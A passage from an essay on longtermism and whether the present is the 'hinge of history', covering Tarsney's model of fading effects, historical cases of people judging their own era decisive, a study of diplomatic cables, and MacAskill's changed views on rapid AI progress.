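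He is not confident that any of these events will happen, and estimates that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be. Most of that third comes from events other than extinction or a takeover by AI. But he thinks someone will probably try to make their power permanent once it is possible, because rulers have so often tried with weaker tools. That prediction is the most plausible part of the argument. The main uncertainty is whether such power could last for millions of years or only for centuries.

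### How quickly do effects fade?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models the view that later events gradually cancel the effects of what we do. Suppose people prevent a catastrophe that would have ended humanity. Their success stops mattering if a later catastrophe ends humanity anyway. It also stops mattering if another intelligent species evolves, or arrives from elsewhere, and would have built a similar civilisation in our place.

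If there is a constant chance k each year that an event of either kind occurs, the probability that the original success still matters after t years is

e^(−kt).

The effect lasts an average of 1/k years. If k is 1 percent, the average is 100 years, and the effect has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If k is 1 in 100,000, the effect has a 99 percent chance of lasting that long.

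Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least 2 in 100 trillion. He gets this deliberately low figure by assuming that all human labour over those 1,000 years could raise the chance by one percentage point, then calculating the share of that labour $1 million can buy.

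If people stay on Earth and keep producing 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit of preventing extinction is

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (6 × 10⁹) / k = 0.00012 / k

years of healthy life. This exceeds 10,000 only if k is below about 1 in 83 million. Mammal species die out far more often than that even without human-made dangers, so on these assumptions public health is the better use of the money. However, the result depends heavily on the cautious starting figures. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as the Earth does now, preventing extinction would be better whenever k was below 0.6 percent.

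Settling other stars changes the calculation more. If settlers move outwards in all directions at a constant speed, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes a speed of one tenth that of light and 300 million people per star. Preventing extinction is then the better choice if k is below about 1 in 7,400, even with the cautious figure for what $1 million can achieve. As long as this cubic growth continues, the expected benefit is proportional to 1/k⁴, so if cancelling events are ten times rarer, the effort is about 10,000 times more valuable.

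Tarsney does not know the true value of k, but shows that even a small chance of a low value can outweigh everything else. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that people settle the stars and, if they do, 1 chance in 1,000 that k is no more than one in a million. Preventing extinction is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health on average. But this benefit depends on a sequence of events with a combined probability of about 1 in 50 billion billion. Tarsney is uneasy about letting such small probabilities decide what people should do, and that unease is reasonable.

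The estimate of k also depends on how likely another civilisation would be to replace us. MacAskill thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that another species on Earth would build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together these guesses reduce the benefit of preventing human extinction by about 75 percent, if a replacement would be as good as us. Carter's model suggests a much lower chance of replacement on Earth. In that model, a hard step is one that takes longer on average than the Earth's habitable lifetime of about 5.5 billion years. If human intelligence was a hard step, the chance that it would evolve again in the next billion years is at most about 17 percent.

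### What lasts and what fades

Tarsney expects changes in values or institutions to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because later people can undo a reform, or make it themselves if nobody has yet. Two episodes in Forethought's essay show how much a change's persistence depends on whether later people can undo it. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade in southern France killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect. Persecution continued, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. It has not recovered in the almost 700 years since. In England, Mary I restored Catholic worship in the 1550s and had Protestants burned, but her half-sister and successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Catholic Mass within a few years of Mary's death.

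The Cathars' destruction lasted because too few remained to revive the sect, whereas Mary's restoration needed a successor who agreed with her. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit Tarsney's expectation. The effects of complete destruction can last without anyone maintaining them, while a policy survives only as long as people in power support it.

An invention can also outlast most of its inventors' influence. Writing has survived for 5,300 years, but people in China and Mesoamerica later invented it independently. If the officials of Uruk had never kept accounts on clay, somebody would probably have been writing by about 1200 BCE. The officials therefore probably gave the world writing about 2,000 years sooner, although later scripts and records would also have been different without them.

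MacAskill and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. In Tarsney's terms, lock-in would mean that k became very small for values and institutions as well as for extinction. Judging by history so far, k is large for most of them, but we can't infer from that what k would be in a world with AI-enforced constitutions. To average over the possibilities, suppose a reform has a 90 percent chance of facing a k of 1 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance of being locked in, with a k of one in a million a year. The probability that it still matters after 10,000 years is then 9.9 percent, almost all of it from the possibility of lock-in. Anyone who thinks lock-in has a real chance of happening should therefore expect most of today's reforms to fade, but still consider what would follow if one lasted.

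To be influential and not merely pivotal, people must also be able to tell which choice is better. Tarsney notes that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they are made. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, experts' political predictions were little better than chance after five years, and no one has a comparable record of forecasts for a century or more. This is a greater problem for lock-in than for extinction. Preventing extinction mainly requires judging that a future with people would be better than one without them, whereas writing a constitution to last a million years requires judging what people will need long after every circumstance known to its writers has changed.

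## Were people in earlier eras right when they thought their own time decisive?

To steer the distant future, people have to recognise which of their choices matter while they are still making them. Many people in the past believed they lived at a decisive moment, and some of their claims are now old enough to check.

### Li Si's advice to the king of Qin

In the third century BCE, several rival states ruled China. Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, urged him to conquer the others at once. In a speech that MacAskill quotes, Li Si called this "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He warned that if the king let it pass, the other lords would form an alliance that not even the legendary Yellow Emperor could have overcome.

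Li Si was partly right. Qin completed its conquests in 221 BCE, and its king became the First Emperor and founded a form of government that lasted, with interruptions, for some 2,000 years. But the opportunity was not unique, since Qin's dynasty fell after about 15 years and the Han dynasty reunited the country soon afterwards, as other rulers did after later divisions. Those who came after Qin may have found unification easier because Qin had done it first, so we cannot tell what would have happened if the king had hesitated.

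MacAskill uses Li Si's speech to illustrate how people overrate events that are vivid to them. The example is awkward because the conquest was in fact important. Li Si also had a reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to persuade a king to go to war.

### Expecting the end of the world

Predictions that the world is about to end have a much worse record. Baptist News Global notes that for two millennia, many Christians have believed they were living in the end times. Over some 25 lifetimes, all those who expected the end within their own were wrong. So were those who expected it in December 2012, when a cycle of the Maya calendar ended. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), 8 percent of people in an international poll in May 2012 expected the world to end on that date.

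The record of failed predictions that the world would end is less informative than it looks, because of an observation selection effect. Only people whose world has not ended can check such predictions, so they will find that every one failed, however great the danger was. But the record does show that people often expect the end when it is not near.

Many people today believe they are living in the end times. In an April 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of American adults said so, including 63 percent of evangelical Protestants and 23 percent of people with no religious affiliation. *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?* (Neiheisel and Djupe, 2026) reports lower figures for a similar question, 33 percent in 2021 and 29 percent in 2023. In Islamic tradition, a guide called the Mahdi appears before the Day of Judgment. Pew's *The World's Muslims* reports that in nine of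 23 countries, at least half of Muslims expected to see his return in their lifetime.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. In the 2022 survey, only 10 percent of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, so many who say we are in the end times may not expect the end soon. When the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues asked 1,409 Americans about the end of the world in general, which could include disasters caused by people, nearly a third thought it would come in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The highest figure is 52 percent, the share of Americans who agreed that the final battle between good and evil "is upon us" in a March 2026 poll, Verasight's *Just over half believe the final battle between good and evil is*. The statement they were shown also included a call to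 stand "with the full armor of God", so some may have agreed with the religious sentiment and not the forecast.

It is also unclear how firmly people hold these beliefs. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's essay points out that few people in 2012 seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them. But Billet and his colleagues found that the beliefs did affect people's views on policy. Those who thought the end was near and humans were causing it favoured more extreme action against global dangers, while those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention.

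Because the belief is so common, it is weak evidence that the end is near. Suppose that a third of people in an ordinary period expect the end soon, and that everyone would expect it if it were near. One person's belief then has a Bayes factor of 3, which would raise a prior of 1 percent to about 3 percent. MacAskill guessed a much lower rate of false alarms, 1 percent, but his guess was about people who find seemingly strong evidence that their time is decisive. The surveys do not show how many people have such evidence.

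Other claims are too vague to check, because almost any later event would fit them. Neiheisel and Djupe quote US Vice President JD Vance as saying that he would not be shocked if these were the end times, but that the end might also be thousands of years away. Seavey's *End-of-History Illusion and the Age of Crisis* (2026) quotes the historian Samuel Moyn as writing that the United States is "poised on the brink of something".

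Seavey connects such claims with a psychological finding that people of all ages think they have changed a great deal but expect to change little from now on. This may help explain why the present feels like a boundary. However, the finding is about individual lives, and people who made the same mistake about history would expect too little change rather than the end of the world.

### The warnings after 1945

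After 1945, some of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb warned that people could now destroy their own civilisation. They were right that this was a new kind of danger, but they did not yet know its full extent. Only in the 1980s did researchers develop the idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight.

We cannot yet judge whether the physicists overestimated the probability of a nuclear war. The chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would have been 44 percent if the risk were 1 percent a year, and 92 percent if it were 0.1 percent a year. Avoiding nuclear war for that long is only about twice as likely with the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the physicists were too worried. The selection effect matters less here than for predictions of the end of the world, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could look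 back on them.

### Diplomats and historians

These examples are few, and people remember them because they are striking. A fairer test would take many events and compare how important they seemed at the time with how important historians later judged them to be.

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody could do well on such a test. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened up to the present. Even this chronicler could not have known how significant the storming of the Bastille was on the day it happened, because that depended on the revolution that followed and on how the revolution changed ideas about who should rule.

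In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested Danto's argument using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and other State Department staff wrote between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, professional historians selected 1,723 of them, or about 1 in 1,130, for the department's official record of foreign policy.

To estimate how important each cable had seemed to its author, the team used 22 labels that officials had attached to cables, such as "secret" or a code word for messages that needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Each label raised or lowered the cable's score by an amount the team chose after reading hundreds of cables.

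Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. The scores also separated the historians' selection well from an equal number of other cables. In the full collection, however, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be in the official record than the lowest-scoring ones.

To imitate Danto's chronicler, the team also trained a machine-learning model to recognize the kinds of cables the historians had selected, using the text of the cables from 1973 to 1978 as well as their labels. The team then tested both methods on about 322,000 cables from 1979, including 168 that the historians had selected.

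| Method | Cables it picked | Correct picks | Selected cables it missed | Share of picks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from officials' labels | 770 | 17 | 151 | 2% |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 | 14% |

The model did better than these figures suggest. Of its 173 wrong picks, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables the historians had selected. If we count those as correct, 55 percent of its picks were right.

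It gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about a policy against hiring gay people. Officials had treated the cable as routine administration, but historians later included it because they saw it as part of the history of gay rights. Nobody could have learned from earlier selections that this subject would matter, because the official record for those years contains no other cable like it.

Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". The study only partly supports this. Officials labelled cables to show who should see them and how quickly, so they could mark one urgent and secret without expecting historians to care about it. The historians also selected only a sample, so they may have left out many cables about events they considered important.

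Another, simpler reason for the low success rates is that so few cables were in the official record. For 1979 the proportion was about 1 in 1,900. Among the cables with the highest scores it was 1 in 45, about 40 times higher. The labels were thus good evidence of importance, but not good enough to overcome such a low initial probability. Similarly, people may have good evidence that their own time matters more than most and still be wrong to think it matters most of all.

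Risi and Sharma's results concern what historians thought a few decades later. Predicting what will matter in a million years should be even harder, except for irreversible events such as human extinction.

### Earlier candidates for the hinge

If people are poor judges of their own time, the most influential period may have passed without anyone noticing. One candidate is a population bottleneck, when a species shrinks to a small number of survivors. If humanity had once consisted of 100 bands of 50 people, each band would have made up 1 percent of the species, the equivalent of more than 80 million people today, and a few bad decisions could have ended human history. But band members could not have known how few other people existed or which choices would help their distant descendants. Like MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, they would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential.

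The start of farming changed the lives of nearly everyone born since, but it did not depend on any single group of early farmers. People invented farming independently several times, which MacAskill takes as a sign that it was not an especially difficult step. If nobody in the Near East had domesticated cereals, people in China and Mexico would probably still have grown rice and maize a few thousand years later. Early farmers wanted food and could not have planned for the states and armies that farming would eventually support.

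The founders of the world religions are stronger candidates, because they were trying to change what people believed and valued. MacAskill concedes that they may have had a rare opportunity for lasting influence. If so, he adds, we should expect the times when new ideologies form to be especially important too.

Religious ideas can last a long time. Many people still expect Jesus to return, nearly 2,000 years after the first Christians did. The early Christians who expected his return in their own lifetime were right that they lived at an important time, but wrong about the reason. The world did not end, and they helped establish a religion that shaped the following centuries. They could hardly have intended this, since they did not expect those centuries to happen.

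The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the clearest earlier case of people who could have had enormous effects and knew it. President Kennedy and his advisers knew nuclear war was a real possibility, and they had 13 days to resolve the crisis. They did not need to predict the distant future to see that they should avoid a war. Very few people had this influence, though, and a donor with a million dollars to spend on ending the crisis could have achieved almost nothing.

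### Does influence grow with knowledge?

MacAskill also uses the ignorance of past people to argue against the hinge claim, separately from the argument about base rates. He reasons that people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both will probably keep growing, so we should expect future people to be more influential than we are.

MacAskill begins with a well-educated European in 1600, who did not know about the dangers of asteroids or very large volcanic eruptions and could have done nothing about them. Educated people still believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed spontaneously in piles of straw. Most importantly, in his view, they accepted slavery and torture and thought that women and people of other religions mattered less than Christian men. If they had set out to improve the distant future, they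 might well have tried to spread values that we now reject.

The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, because people could already foresee some dangers from new technology. But in 1970 they did not know about nuclear winter and could have done little to make AI or engineered viruses safer. Philosophers had hardly begun to study how to value the lives of future people, which became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984.

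MacAskill finds the same trend in how well people could help their own contemporaries. In the 1920s, nobody had cheap medicines that could save lives in the poorest countries. By the 1970s such medicines existed, and eradicating smallpox turned out to be an extraordinarily good use of money. Even then, he argues, a donor could not have reliably identified such successes in advance.

We still do not know some things that would help us choose well, such as how likely civilisation would be to recover from a major disaster, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage. MacAskill sees a tension between this view and Parfit's claim that we live at the hinge of history, because later generations who know much more about ethics should be able to do more good.

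A simple example shows when it is worth waiting for better knowledge. Suppose we have a 60 percent chance of making the right decision about how to use some money, and our successors would have an 80 percent chance. The right decision is worth 1 unit and the wrong one nothing. We should pass the money on if the chance that they will still be able to use it is more than

0.6 / 0.8 = 75 percent.

If the opportunity has a 1 percent chance of disappearing each year, the chance that it is still available falls below 75 percent after 29 years. Waiting is worthwhile only if people can learn enough within that time. Growing knowledge is a strong reason to put off a decision unless somebody else may soon settle the matter for good.

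Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has found a long-run trend. MacAskill compares the present with 1600, 1920 and 1970, but says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in, say, 1200. His evidence mainly supports the claim that we are more influential than everyone before us, which, by his own reasoning about priors, should have been very improbable before considering any evidence.

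Mogensen also finds it surprising that later people could have more influence, because causes come before their effects. Earlier people shaped our world, including our opportunities and aims, and we cannot change theirs. If a teacher in 1600 inspired a line of students that led to a modern vaccine, the teacher contributed to everything the vaccine achieved. MacAskill can still count the vaccine's inventor as more influential, but only by treating the teacher's contribution as an investment, which his definition of influence excludes. His argument therefore depends on the distinction between spending and investing, which Mogensen finds unclear.

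These replies weaken the argument but do not remove the advantage of knowing more. A larger problem is that influence can peak at particular times even if it rises over the long run. The officials who handled the missile crisis probably had more influence over human survival than most officials have had since, even though people today know more. MacAskill's three dates cannot show how often such peaks occur or whether we are living in one.

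### MacAskill's change of mind

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours where he said that human-level AI might be only a few years away, MacAskill also explained why he had become less sceptical of the hinge claim. He had earlier argued from the outside view, which starts from base rates and long-run trends. On that view, we are unlikely to live at a special time, and technology should keep advancing at about the pace of the past century. He had come to think that the inside view, which starts from how a particular process works, produced better forecasts.

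MacAskill's first example is the coronavirus. In early 2020 most countries had few cases, but infections were growing exponentially. If 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, 64,000 are infected after a month. People who took this seriously saw that daily life was about to change, while someone who went by previous years would have expected an ordinary spring. He thinks people who reasoned this way about exponential growth also made better forecasts about when a vaccine would arrive, how fast solar power would grow and how much AI would improve as developers used more computing power. Some of them bet money on their forecasts and did far better than the market.

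This partly answers his own earlier objection that we have no reason to trust our reasoning about such matters. But he admitted that he had compared the two approaches only informally and wished he had done it more formally. Without a list of forecasts made in advance, it is easy to remember the successes and forget the failures.

Suppose that good forecasters get such questions right 80 percent of the time and poor ones 40 percent. Four independent successes then have a Bayes factor of

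(0.8 / 0.4)⁴ = 16

in favour of the forecasters being good. Each failure would divide this by 3, so two forgotten failures would reduce it to less than 2. Forecasts based on a mechanism do sometimes fail. Kremer's rule for population growth, for example, stopped working in the late twentieth century.

MacAskill also acknowledged that superforecasters do not share many of his current views. Their disagreement deserves weight because of their forecasting records. But events since the interview have supported his view on the speed of AI research. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is an early sign of the acceleration he expected.

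He has another argument that does not depend on anyone's track record. Developers have been increasing their spending on AI much faster than the economy grows, and they can do this only until AI makes up a large part of the economy. If spending began at 0.1 percent of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed world output within seven years. AI should therefore advance unusually fast during the few years when spending can still grow this fast. This is a good reason to single out the next five or ten years, although it does not show that developers will reach human-level AI before the growth in spending slows.

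His change of mind should make us take the possibility of a rapid acceleration in technology more seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that this is the most influential time in history. The forecasts he cites covered only a few years, and none of them tested whether anyone can predict which changes will last.
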